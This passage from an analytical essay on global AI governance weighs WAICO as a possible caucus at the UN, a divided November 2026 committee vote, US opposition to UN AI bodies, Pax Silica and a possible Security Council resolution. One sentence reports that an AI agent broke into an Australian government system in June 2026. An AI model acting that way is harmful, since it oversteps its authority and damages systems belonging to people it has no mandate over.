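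WAICO could also replace the Dialogue by default. If the Assembly let the Dialogue lapse after May 2027, WAICO's annual session would become one of the few regular meetings on AI governance open to developing countries. The American government opposes both, and its opposition to the Dialogue would then have helped make the Chinese group more important.

### WAICO as a caucus

The third account is that WAICO will prepare common positions for use at the UN. Basu favours this account, as do Guey and colleagues. The Council hasn't met, so there is no direct evidence yet, but a UN vote in November 2026 gives some idea of how united WAICO's members are.

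Russia introduced a draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters and includes every UN member. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and development and addressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly normally considers the committee's texts in December.

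Zambia abstained, although it is a founding member of WAICO and co-chairs the Group of Friends with China, which backed the draft. The abstention of China's main partner on this subject suggests that there is not yet a disciplined caucus. Most of the support also came from outside WAICO. Even if all 37 of its other founding members voted for the draft, at least 42 of the 79 votes in favour came from countries outside the organisation, including Mexico.

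The vote is an imperfect test because Russia wrote the draft, and some governments may have been reluctant to support anything Russia proposed. The vote also did not divide the UN's supporters from its opponents, although Mills calls it a split over who has the authority to make AI rules. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. All of these governments had supported the Panel nine months earlier. The United States instead objected that the text favoured particular technologies.

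The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is better evidence for the caucus account. All nine countries that issued its AI declaration in 2025 signed the WAICO treaty within eleven months, while India stayed out of both. Countries that had already agreed on language about AI in one group seem to have joined the next one together. Basu expects China to use WAICO to connect its AI cooperation centres, including the one it opened with BRICS in Shanghai in January 2025.

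However, these countries can already coordinate at the UN without WAICO. In July 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by Tajikistan on AI and development in Central Asia. On broader questions, developing countries can work through the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members and usually speaks together with China. Its membership list includes 29 of WAICO's 37 known founding members, not counting China. In February, the group's delegate spoke in support of the Panel and regretted that the United States had forced a vote.

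WAICO could still add a permanent staff. The Group of 77 has only a small office and must find wording that suits members as different as Singapore and Somalia, so its statements tend to be general. A secretariat in Shanghai could write detailed proposals months before a UN session and give every member's delegation the same briefing. This would save small countries time and give more influence to whoever wrote the first draft.

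The caucus account is therefore the most plausible forecast, but the UN evidence so far fits the complement account somewhat better, because China has mostly used the UN's bodies and praised them. The two accounts are compatible, since a caucus needs a UN meeting at which to present its positions. A joint text from WAICO's members at the New York session in May 2027 would be good evidence of a caucus, especially if it included wording that China disliked.

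### The American position

The United States wrote the UN's first AI resolution in 2024 but came to oppose the UN's AI bodies after the US change of government in January 2025. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

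Kratsios gave his reasons at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that AI governance has to serve particular people, so "it must be local". He criticised the UN Dialogue by name for its "general atmosphere of fear", and said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

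This argument is partly reasonable. Zambia's government knows better than a committee in Geneva how a Zambian clinic should use AI, and international meetings do produce a lot of symbolic text. But the argument is weak for dangers that cross borders. When an AI agent in one country breaks into a government system in another, as happened to Australia in June 2026, local governance in the second country can't control the developer. Governments at the Dialogue also put capacity building ahead of safety, so talk of risk doesn't seem to have displaced development.

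The American government also takes part in UN discussions more than one would expect from its slogans. The working-level White House adviser it sent to Geneva spoke about adoption and economic growth. Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The administration is apparently willing to talk but not to accept an international body's authority. The Panel and the Dialogue have no authority over anyone, so it must mostly object to what they might become.

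### Pax Silica and the UN

Pax Silica has no formal link with the UN and couldn't easily get one in its present form. The General Assembly gives observer status only to states and intergovernmental organisations, and Pax Silica has no council or secretariat that could sign an agreement on its behalf.

Many Pax Silica members support the UN bodies that the United States opposes. Australia, Israel and South Korea, which signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch, joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue. Costa Rica and El Salvador both joined Pax Silica in June 2026. These governments evidently see no conflict between securing their chip supplies with Washington and discussing AI at the UN. American pressure has not changed their votes, at least on a subject where almost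 no other country sided with the United States.

The UN also can't do some of Pax Silica's work, because Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips, has had no seat there since the General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971. Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement, but China would never allow Taiwan's government to join such discussions in a UN body. Taiwan is also missing from WAICO.

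### Universal but slow

The UN's main advantage is that almost every country is a member. Its advisory body on AI found in 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Each of them has a vote in the General Assembly, as do the United States and China. Interest in AI has also grown. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches in the Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

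The UN's slowness matters more for AI than for most subjects. The Panel's first report came about 21 months after the Global Digital Compact. If the capacity of AI agents doubles every seven months, the slower of the Panel's estimates, it grew eightfold in that time (2³). At the faster estimate of four months, it grew nearly fortyfold (2^5.25 ≈ 38). The UN takes longer than a single determined state to get a new body agreed, but not obviously longer to get it working. China got WAICO's treaty signed in under 21 months, but the organisation still has no working Council, whereas the UN has already held its first Dialogue and published a report.

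Weak enforcement is harder to fix. The UN can convene companies, as the ITU did in July with a commission that includes executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. But that commission's priority is to connect people who are offline, and it gives no one the power to inspect a laboratory.

Only the Security Council can impose binding duties on every UN member. To do so, it needs nine of its fifteen votes, and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) may vote against. At the end of 2025, just four Council members supported a joint statement on AI, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. On 23 September 2026, France chaired the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting was a briefing, and a binding resolution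 was not a realistic outcome while Kratsios was warning against global governance.

The veto means the Council can never force a rule on the United States or China, the two countries where it would matter most. But once those two agree, the Council can quickly extend their agreement to everyone else. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Seven months later it adopted resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A treaty would have taken years and would not have bound governments that declined to join.

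A similar resolution on AI could require every state to make developers protect the weights of dangerous models and report serious accidents. Russia would have to accept it, and conceivably would if it covered only civilian AI and ruled out foreign inspections. This approach has drawbacks. Pakistan and others complained that Resolution 1540 let fifteen governments legislate for the whole world, and many poorer countries took years to pass the laws it required because they lacked the lawyers and money. WAICO could help its members write and apply such laws, which is the kind of training it says it will offer.

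All of this depends on the United States and China agreeing first, and the UN can do little to bring that about. One participant in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues suggested that the UN's most plausible role was as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing bodies without creating new frameworks. A modest start would be to ask WAICO, Pax Silica and the network of AI safety institutes to report to the New York session on what they have done and to answer questions from countries outside each group. None of them would have to accept UN authority, though the American government might still refuse even this limited request.
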